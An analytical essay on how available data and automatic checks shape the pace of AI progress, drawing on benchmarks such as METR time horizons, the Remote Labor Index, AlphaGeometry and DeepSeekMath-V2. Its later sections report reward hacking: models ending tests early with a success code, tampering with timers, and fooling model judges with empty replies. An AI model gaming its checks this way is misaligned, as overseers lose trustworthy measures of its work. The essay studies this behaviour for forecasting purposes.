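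DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to imitate strong players from about 30 million positions in recorded games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. It predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day. Human data was therefore unnecessary in Go, where a program can produce its own data by playing.

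Computing power explains the timing of AlphaGo Zero better than the automatic check does. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing itself and came close to the best human players. The check and the basic idea of self-play were available about 25 years before AlphaGo Zero. According to a 2018 OpenAI analysis, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and AlphaGo Zero. Better methods also helped. In 2019, the Go program KataGo overtook a comparable program while using about a fiftieth of the computing power. The check still mattered because it let DeepMind use its computing power for self-play training without paying anyone to judge the games.

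Theorem proving has a similar history. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and by about 1970 mathematicians had computer languages for checking proofs. Olympiad problems stayed out of reach for another half century. AlphaProof solved three in 2024, with the help of pretraining, millions of practice problems and a lot of computing power. AlphaProof couldn't have trained this way without a proof checker, but proof checkers had existed for decades, so they can't explain the timing of the breakthrough.

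A more recent case is ARC-AGI-2, a collection of unfamiliar visual puzzles with exact answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Progress on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, has already been fast. OpenAI claims a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its standard setup for comparing models. Even the lower score is high for puzzles that web text does little to prepare a model for.

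### Data without an exact check

A sentence usually has many good translations, so no program can decide exactly whether a translation is right. Around 1990, IBM researchers nevertheless built programs that learned to translate from the English and French records of the Canadian parliament, later using about 1.8 million pairs of sentences. Google's switch to neural networks in 2016 brought a much larger improvement. Human raters found about 60% fewer errors, on average, than in its previous system's translations.

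Machine translation researchers had a rough automatic score called BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with one written by a person. Google trained a translation model with reinforcement learning on a similar score. The model's BLEU score rose, but human raters saw no improvement. Progress in translation had come from imitating human translations, which didn't require an exact automatic check, and training on a rough score added little.

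Image generation also advanced without an exact check. DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, learned from 250 million captioned images, and by 2022 a public collection called LAION-5B listed 5.85 billion. But the web had held vast numbers of captioned images for years before programs could draw good pictures from a description, and parliamentary translations were available long before 2016. In both fields, abundant data made fast progress possible, but when that progress came depended on better methods and more computing power.

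### Household robotics

Household robotics has little data and few automatic checks. Open X-Embodiment, a collection assembled by 21 institutions in 2023, contains about a million recorded robot movements. The web holds trillions of words but no comparable store of recordings showing how a robot should move its joints to fold a shirt. Checking is also hard because someone may have to inspect the shirt and then unfold it before the robot can try again. Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Margondai and colleagues.

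This slow progress in robotics fits the explanation, but it can't show whether the lack of data or the lack of automatic checks matters more. Robots also have problems that language models don't. They break, they have to react in real time, and clumsy hands limit what even a perfect program could do.

Anthropic recently reported that its model Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. The company also says, in the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model outperformed most robot-specific systems on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot. If so, skills from other training carried over to a field with little data of its own, which complicates the link between plentiful data and fast progress. But this is a company's account of its own product, and a simulated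 robot doesn't have to deal with the clutter of a real kitchen.

### METR's comparison across fields

Seven famous cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and they are famous partly because their histories are striking. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) makes a more systematic comparison. METR had already measured time horizons in software, where the time a task takes people is a good guide to whether a model can do it. The paper estimates time horizons for nine existing benchmarks that have public scores and some information about how long the tasks take people.

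Most of these benchmarks report only an overall percentage, so METR had to estimate the horizon from that score. On its own software tasks, doubling the length of a task multiplied a model's odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. METR assumed the same factor for other benchmarks where it had no better information. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person ten minutes and a model solves 80% of them. With a factor of 1.8, the model's estimated horizon, the task length at which it has even odds of success, would be about 50 minutes. If the true factor were only 1.28, the horizon would be about eight hours.

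METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if the factor was below 1.28 for more than half of the models. This removed video understanding, where length hardly affected success. METR used a different method for Tesla's driver-assistance system.

Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, programming contests, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use, where a model operates websites or desktop programs.

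The growth rates differed much less than the levels. Horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as those in software, so METR described computer use as roughly two years behind. At one doubling every four months, a fiftyfold gap equals about 23 months of growth. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. A late start explains these figures better than a permanent slowdown from missing data, which should have made the computer-use horizon grow more slowly as well as be shorter.

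The horizon grew at different rates in some domains, doubling about every three months in mathematics contests but only about every 20 months for Tesla's driving system. After seeing an early version of these results, a commenter on *Cross-domain time horizon* wrote that they would probably have predicted mathematics to be fastest and driving slowest. Their reasons were close to those in the explanation, namely that mathematics needs only text and that developers know the correct answers, so a model can't cheat the check. But the commenter said they weren't confident in this prediction and wished they had made it before seeing the results.

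Driving doesn't fit the data half of the explanation well. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with the system, so a simple shortage of recordings can't explain its slow progress. Most of those miles are uneventful, though, and provide little data on the rare situations that cause accidents. Tesla also may not represent the field well. Another commenter noted that its competitor Waymo is closer to the state of the art, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures that METR would need.

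### What computer use shows about data and checks

Tests of computer use are scored automatically, just like tests of programming. OSWorld runs a program that inspects the files and settings after the model has finished. A lack of automatic checks therefore can't explain why models started so far behind at computer use. A shortage of data is more plausible, because the web contains many finished documents but few recordings of the mouse movements and clicks that produced them. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. METR notes that poor clicking may not be the whole problem, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure as text.

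The checks may still have been hard to use in training, as with DeepSeek's slow software tests, because a developer has to start a virtual desktop for every attempt and wait while the model works through many screens.

Computer use then caught up quickly. During 2025 the best score on OSWorld almost tripled and reached the 72.4% success rate of the people tested on it. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra led the field in computer use and had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Models have advanced so far at software tasks that METR can no longer measure the best ones well. Since May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. So a lack of existing data was a good guide to which field was behind in early 2025, but not to how long it would stay behind.

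### Work that people have to judge

If automatic checks matter a great deal, AI should have advanced more slowly at work that only a person can judge. The largest study of such work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers that 41 language models gave to about 12,000 text-based assignments from people's jobs. Workers with relevant experience rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. Overall, 60% of the answers met this standard.

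| Type of work | Answers acceptable without edits | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
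| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Computing and mathematics came out slightly below average, though they would have ranked near the top if only data and checks mattered. Part of the reason is that their assignments were longer. Given the study's overall relationship between length and success, the extra length could account for about five of the eight points that separate computing and mathematics from office support.

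The study's design also removed much of the advantage that programming gets from automatic checks. The researchers asked for answers of no more than 700 words and left out work that involves opening files or using other software, so a model that had learned to write a program, run it and fix the errors couldn't use that skill. Standards may also differ between occupations, so lawyers may simply be harder to please than repair workers. The repair assignments covered only the written part of the job, not the repairs themselves.

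The study is more useful for comparing rates of progress. From spring 2024 to summer 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%. With a few exceptions, newer models improved by similar amounts across types of work.

The researchers also calculated that the length of assignment a model could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This isn't directly comparable with METR's longer doubling time for software, because success on the worker-rated assignments depended so little on length that a small improvement in quality was enough to double the length. A fairer comparison uses the odds of success on a task of fixed length. On the worker-rated assignments, these odds rose by about 40% a year. On METR's software tasks, where the length doubles every four months, they rose roughly sixfold a year if each doubling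 multiplies the odds by 1.8, METR's average. With the flatter relationship between success and length that *Crashing Waves* found in METR's data, the rise is two- to threefold.

By this measure, AI advanced faster at software than at office work in general, as the explanation predicts. But software also differs from office work in other ways, including how much money AI companies expect to make from it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automatic checks.

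### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, compared models with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. Both produced finished pieces of work from 44 occupations, and other professionals judged the work without knowing who had made it. The best models' performance was improving roughly linearly over time. In 2025, the judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. In updated results, the top model reached about 74%.

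Progress on tasks with automatic checks doesn't always carry over to this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found in September that GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on its index of programming ability. But on the company's version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. The reason may be effort rather than ability, since Astra averaged 24 steps per task and Sol averaged 45.

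Progress on the Remote Labor Index has been much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and software, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success if it is at least as good.

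When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best score of 15.8% by July 2026, and *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports 41.3% by November 10. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in a little over a year, faster than on METR's software tasks. Much of that rise comes from one model, Fable 5.2, but the next best system scored 21.3%, still about a tenfold rise in the odds.

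This is the strongest evidence that AI can advance quickly without an exact check. The types of project that went well also don't fit a simple version of the explanation, since AI systems did best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports, and finding and organising data, while programming projects often failed. Clients judge a whole freelance program, including how it looks and whether it is pleasant to use, so passing software tests is only part of the job.

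Better models were only part of the reason for the rise. By July, the Center for AI Safety was running the models in stronger software, with a second AI system that reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. It allowed up to $150 of computing per project for the most expensive model. The models also used programming tools to do the work, so skills learned from checkable programming tasks may have helped them make videos and 3D models. If so, automatic checks contributed to progress even on work that can't be graded automatically.

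The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its results matched the human evaluators' results on older models, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

| Model | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models correctly but greatly exaggerated how well the new ones had done. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a realistic picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. Catching this required opening the 3D file and looking around, and AI judges are still bad at operating 3D software. The work therefore lacked a reliable automatic check, so the gains on it can't be dismissed as progress on a checkable task.

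### The selection objection

Almost all measurements of AI progress come from benchmarks, and most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can score. This could make checkable tasks appear to advance faster even if they don't. Suppose AI were improving equally fast in 100 fields, half of them easy to check. If researchers built benchmarks for 40 of the checkable fields and 5 of the others, a list of fast-improving benchmarks would contain eight checkable fields for every one that is hard to check. Jason Wei himself remarked that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, which weakens the support that benchmark results give his verifier's law.

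METR acknowledges the same problem in its comparison of fields. All its data except for driving came from benchmarks, which are usually cheap to run and score and therefore easy to train on. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but the benchmarks METR used barely test the main skills of either. The finding that growth rates are similar across fields might not hold if someone could measure the missing fields.

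The objection also applies within programming, because a program can pass its tests and still be poor work. In August 2025, METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from open-source projects. When the researchers reviewed the code, none of it was ready to add to the project without changes. The problems included missing tests, poor formatting and code that was hard to maintain. METR says performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

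Such a gap lowers estimates of what AI can do, but it doesn't necessarily change estimates of how fast it is improving. If people always accepted half of the programs that passed the tests, the accepted share would grow at the same rate as the test score. But if developers trained models on tests and neglected everything else, the gap would widen. METR says it doesn't know whether the difference between benchmarks and real work is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress.

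In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved forecasting questions from a set that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. He checked where each result fell within the range of outcomes that forecasters had predicted. Taken together, the results were spread evenly across these ranges, as we would expect if the forecasts were unbiased.

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance. One interpretation is that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind, as one would expect if benchmarks overstate overall progress.

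Prieto doubts how much this pattern means. Some of the hardware questions concerned a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, not AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, too early to capture any economic effects of those models. A share price or a count of papers also isn't a task, so the contrast doesn't test whether AI improves faster at checkable tasks than at uncheckable ones.

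The Remote Labor Index and GDPval partly answer the selection objection, because their creators chose work that people are paid for and accepted the cost of human judges. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that these tasks are still well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer gets a written brief and the necessary files, while an employee often has to find out what the problem is and whom to ask about it. Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

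## Can missing data and missing checks be manufactured?

Early in 2025, models were far worse than people at operating desktop software, probably because they had few recordings of it to learn from. By the end of the year, they had matched the people tested on OSWorld. A shortage of data or checks slows progress only while it lasts, so a forecaster who finds one also has to judge whether developers can fix it. If they can fix it within a year or two, the shortage is weak evidence about how well models will do the task in five years.

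### How much text is left

The best-known shortage is of text in general. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected in *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) that developers would use up all high-quality text before 2026. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

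The date moved because researchers had learned to use existing text better. Carefully filtered web pages trained models at least as well as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Developers could also train models on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it another two to five times. In 2024, Semafor quoted Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, as saying that the internet was growing by only about 7% a year, while training collections were growing by 200%. At the latter rate, a developer who starts with the 14.8 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek-R1 would reach 300 trillion in just under three years.

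The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much running out of text would matter. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, going from 14.8 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers a model's loss by only about 0.05, or about 0.02 with the corrected constants. By comparison, going from one billion tokens to ten billion lowers it by 0.59. These figures extrapolate far beyond the original experiments, but they suggest that more text of the usual kind would add little. A forecaster interested in one task should care more about whether any of the text covers that task.

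Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought this had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Data Stewards, summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that mixing synthetic and real text can speed up pretraining, but that the resulting models are no better than those trained on good real text.

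The successes probably came in mathematics and programming because, in those fields, a program can find and discard many of the mistakes a model makes when it writes its own training data. In other fields, developers may need a way to check answers before they can manufacture the data.

### AlphaGeometry

The clearest case of manufactured data is AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of the system that solved the geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. Few geometry proofs existed in a form that a computer could check, so the researchers used a computer to generate both the problems and the proofs.

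Their program began with about a billion random diagrams. For each one, a deduction engine applied fixed rules of geometry, without making mistakes, to work out every fact it could. The program then traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram its proof had used.

Some of those parts are needed to prove the fact but not to state it. Suppose a diagram contains a triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC, and the midpoint D of BC. The engine uses D to prove that the angles at B and C are equal, but D isn't needed to state that fact. The program can therefore pose a problem about the triangle alone and make "add the midpoint of BC" the first step of the solution. Adding a useful point is the creative part of many olympiad geometry problems, and the deduction engine can't do it by itself.

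After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million problems with proofs, including 9 million that required an added point. They trained a small language model on these, without using any human proofs. When AlphaGeometry attempts a problem, the engine first deduces what it can. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests a point to add and the engine tries again.

| System | Olympiad geometry problems solved, out of 30 |
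|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Deduction engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry trained on a fifth of the data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |

Other researchers later reached 27 by combining AlphaGeometry with the best earlier program, an algebraic method. The manufactured data accounts for most of AlphaGeometry's lead over the deduction engine. A forecaster in 2021 who expected slow progress because of the lack of machine-readable geometry proofs would have been proved wrong within three years.

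Training data for geometry is unusually easy to manufacture. Geometric facts can be written in a small formal language, although AlphaGeometry's version could not express about a quarter of olympiad geometry problems since 2000. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine also guarantees that every proof it produces is correct. Law is harder because no engine can deduce every true consequence of a randomly generated dispute.

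Researchers have tried to do without such a guarantee. *Powering Verifiable Learning via Automated Evolutionary Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that starts from a few human examples and generates problems, candidate solutions and checks together. According to the paper, models doing this kind of work commonly make things up and often write checks that are too weak to separate strong solutions from weak ones. To address these faults, the system keeps methods whose checks agree with human-annotated checks. It therefore needs far less human data but still relies on people to set the standard.

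The same approach works for websites. In *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, Brandon Trabucco and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon had language models invent browser tasks, attempt them and judge the results. Training on these attempts made a small model a good web agent. This is one way around the lack of recordings that had held back computer use.

### Recording people at work

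Developers can also collect data from people doing their jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites press reports that Meta has begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots, and that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals' daily work. Start-ups are building virtual workplaces, with an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser, where a model can practise an office job. These reports are evidence that companies are trying to produce the missing data, but not that training on the recordings works.

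A more lasting source would be the use of AI itself. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, three MIT economists model an economy where doing a task produces the data that later improves AI at it. In their model, the productivity of AI at task *i* is

productivity = f × A^η

where *A* is the amount of useful data for the task. The number *f* reflects how well data for this task turns into productivity, and it can be higher for tasks that are easy to check. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so the returns diminish. If η is 0.5, for example, a firm needs four times as much data to double productivity.

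Some tasks have a "cold start" problem, because AI is useless at them until it has a minimum amount of data. The economists represent this by subtracting a constant *C* from the productivity formula and counting any negative result as zero. AI becomes productive only when *A* passes (C/f)^(1/η). With η at 0.5, doubling *C* quadruples the data a task needs to get started. Firms now hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce this initial data. Farboodi and colleagues expect that once AI can do a task at all, ordinary use will supply the rest of the data.

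Data can also spill over between tasks. The amount *A* for one task is the sum of the data from all tasks, each weighted by how much it helps with that one. If a chain of spillovers links every task to every other, the model predicts that AI will eventually do nearly all of them, whatever data each had at the start. AI may still learn some tasks much earlier than others, because a closely linked core of tasks can improve quickly from its own data while little of that data reaches the rest.

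Without spillovers, the outcome depends on how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. If replacement is difficult, the economy still needs the data-poor tasks and keeps performing them, so their data builds up and AI eventually automates them too. If replacement is easy, firms move their computing power to the data-rich tasks, which then generate even more data, and some tasks may never be automated.

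With a fixed stock of capital, automation in this model can be fast at first but always slows down, because the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. If the share were proportional to 1/*t* and reached 10% after five years, it would not reach 1% until 50 years had passed. The economists also find that growth becomes explosive if firms can keep investing in more capital, so the slowdown depends on capital staying fixed, which it would not do in an investment boom.

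The model is theoretical, and nobody has fitted it to real tasks. It assumes that a task's economic productivity rises as the AI's statistical loss falls, which the economists call a substantial assumption. In their equations, human work adds as much data as AI work does, but a nurse's shift produces no training data unless somebody records it. The model is most useful for distinguishing two kinds of shortage. A task just below its threshold may need only one hiring campaign to get started, whereas a task far below it, with no similar tasks to learn from, could stay there for a long time.

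### Preparing the check beforehand

Jason Wei makes a similar point about checks in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where he argues that a task may be hard to check only because nobody has done the preparation. Reading a stranger's program to see whether it works is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can check any number of programs. An answer key likewise makes solutions to a contest problem easy to check.

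When a check is prepared in advance, the expert is paid once for the whole task instead of for every answer. Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour spends ten hours writing a set of tests, and a model then makes a million attempts. Checking each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, plus the computing. If the expert instead spent five minutes reading each attempt, the bill would be more than $8 million.

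For some problems, a developer can write the check without knowing any answer. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side length 1. Even if nobody knows the best arrangement, a developer can write a program that confirms the pieces fit and measures the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking, works on problems of this kind.

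Preparation doesn't always help this much. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will confirm many correct answers, but a name missing from the list may belong to a less famous player. Good essays and diagnoses vary even more, and no list could contain them all.

### Rubrics and model judges

Where no answer key is possible, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer, and have a language model apply it. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested this as a training method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). For each question, a language model wrote a rubric based on an expert's reference answer and gave each criterion a weight. A second model decided which criteria each answer from the model being trained met. In the simplest version, the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

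Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. The rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 3 for not recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 8 out of 10, or a reward of 0.8. The judge should apply these criteria more consistently than it would rate the answer as a whole, because each criterion is narrower.

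On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, this training improved scores by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that gave each answer only an overall mark. On a multiple-choice science test, the improvement was up to 7%. The smaller figure may be more trustworthy because the science test has an answer key, while HealthBench is graded by a model with a rubric. Since the training also used a rubric judge, some of the HealthBench gain may have come from learning what such judges reward.

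A rubric can also help while a model is answering, without any training. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) ran two copies of a model on hard clinical questions and showed the rubric or similar hints to only one of them. They blended the two copies' predictions for the first part of the answer, then kept the continuations that were closest to what the informed copy would have written. Scores rose by up to 26.5%. But the rubric works as a hint here, and a doctor with a new patient has no rubric for that case.

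In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that model judges often accepted replies containing no answer, such as a lone colon or the phrase "Let's solve this problem step by step", even when the judges had a correct reference answer to compare them with. They discovered this when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings, which its judge kept rewarding. Developers can repair a fault like this once they find it, and the researchers largely fixed this one by training a new judge on examples of these empty replies.

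### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

The 2025 olympiad showed that models could write difficult proofs without a proof checker. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. Each scored 35 points out of 42. The olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's and had to agree on every score.

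Neither company explained its training in much detail. OpenAI said it used a general-purpose model without access to tools or the internet, and credited new reinforcement learning methods and more computing when the model was answering. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that proofs several pages long are hard to verify, and that progress on them meant going beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards. Google DeepMind said its system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several lines of reasoning in parallel. The company trained it on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it a curated collection of good solutions, and included general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions. The results show that a formal checker is unnecessary, but neither company said what scored the proofs during training instead.

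DeepSeek published a method four months later, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had a model attempt them. Experts graded a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a serious flaw. DeepSeek then trained a language model as a verifier, to list the faults in a proof and grade it. The closer its grade was to the expert's, the higher its reward.

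A verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right grade while listing faults that weren't there. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the grade, and included its assessment in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's criticism, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate.

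Finally, DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and to criticise and grade its own proofs. The verifier's grade for the proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. The table shows the reward, assuming that any honest criticism is of full quality.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
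| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model does better to report that it can't find a proof than to present a faulty one as correct. If it can spot faults in its draft, it can correct them before submitting the final version.

As the proofs improved, they began to contain errors that were new to the verifier, so it needed graded examples of them. DeepSeek got these by running the verifier many times on each proof and using other runs to confirm the faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human graders entirely.

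DeepSeek reports that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The Putnam result took a great deal of computing, because the system kept a pool of proofs for each problem, ran the verifier 64 times on each proof, and used the criticism to write better ones, for up to 16 rounds. Both sets of problems were public before DeepSeek released the model, so contamination is possible, although the verifier's skill could not have come from published solutions alone.

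For a forecaster, how quickly DeepSeek developed a way to check proofs matters more than the scores. In January 2025, it left proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to check them, and by November it had built one. It needed experts to start the process, and it chose a field where experts usually agree on whether an argument is valid. Legal arguments would be harder to grade this way, because two good lawyers may grade the same argument differently.

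### When a model's judgement helps

A model that judges answers can be useful only if it rejects wrong ones more often than right ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this for 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model kept answering a question until another accepted an answer. The researchers defined the benefit as

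verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of about 27 percentage points. If the judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to about 3 points, even though it still accepts 90% of the right ones.

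Models gained least from judging their own answers. Better problem-solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a related model. They were most useful as judges of models from other families, whose mistakes differed from their own. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic, probably because a judge can recheck the steps of a calculation, but rereading an answer won't help if it doesn't know a historical date.

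The researchers suggest that newer models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while working. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

These findings concern choosing among answers, but they also matter for training. If a judge misses the same mistakes a model makes, training the model on its verdicts will reinforce them. A closely related model judged DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, yet DeepSeekMath-V2 still improved, probably because the verifier had first been trained on human grades to find faults. Lu and colleagues used models with no special training as judges. The largest had 72 billion parameters, so today's best models may judge better.

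A model's confidence also contains some information about whether it is right. Giannone and colleagues generated many answers to each question and chose the one whose final part the model was least uncertain about, measured word by word. On seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, this did about as well as majority voting. The method also works when no two answers are alike, which makes voting impossible. In computer-aided design, it chose designs about 20% better than a single attempt. However, it can't correct mistakes the model makes confidently.

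### Models exploit faulty checks

An imperfect check can guide training for a while and then start to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large judge stand in for the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate its ratings. They then generated many answers, picked the one that a small judge rated highest, and looked up its true rating. The results followed the formula

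true improvement = d × (α − β × d)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the judge. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the improvement peaks when *d* is 5 and is gone by the time *d* reaches 10. The small judge's own ratings keep rising throughout, so a developer who watches only those won't notice the decline. Larger judges allowed more improvement before it set in. For a forecaster, this means that early gains from a manufactured check may not continue.

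Programming tests have the same weakness, although they are among the best checks available. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model in training had found a way to end a program before all the tests had run and return a code that meant success. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, spread to many of the model's training tasks because the trick worked on nearly all of them. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 that year, the model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at open-ended research problems, for example by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its code ran. It cheated much less often on METR's other tasks. One likely reason is that the research problems let it read the scoring program.

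Reward hacking has since become frequent enough to make progress hard to measure. METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores the attempts in which the model cheated. METR considers neither figure robust. The gap is about 24-fold, or more than four doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. This happened in software, where checks are supposed to be easy, and a rubric for consulting reports would presumably be easier to exploit than a set of program tests.

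### Slow outcomes and neglected tasks

For some tasks, the true result takes years to arrive and can't be sped up. A developer can't wait ten years to learn whether a business strategy worked before running the next round of training. Old records help partly, because their outcomes are already known. A model can practise predicting which patients survived, for example. But the records show only what happened after the treatment a doctor chose. If the model recommends a different one, nobody knows how the patient would have done. Developers can ask experts to judge the recommendation instead, but the model then learns to give answers the experts approve of, including any mistakes they share.

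Other checks are missing only because no one has bothered to build them. In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy said that AI had made dramatic progress in programming partly because programs are easy to test (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also said that programming is worth a lot to business customers, so the largest part of AI developers' staff works on making models better at it.

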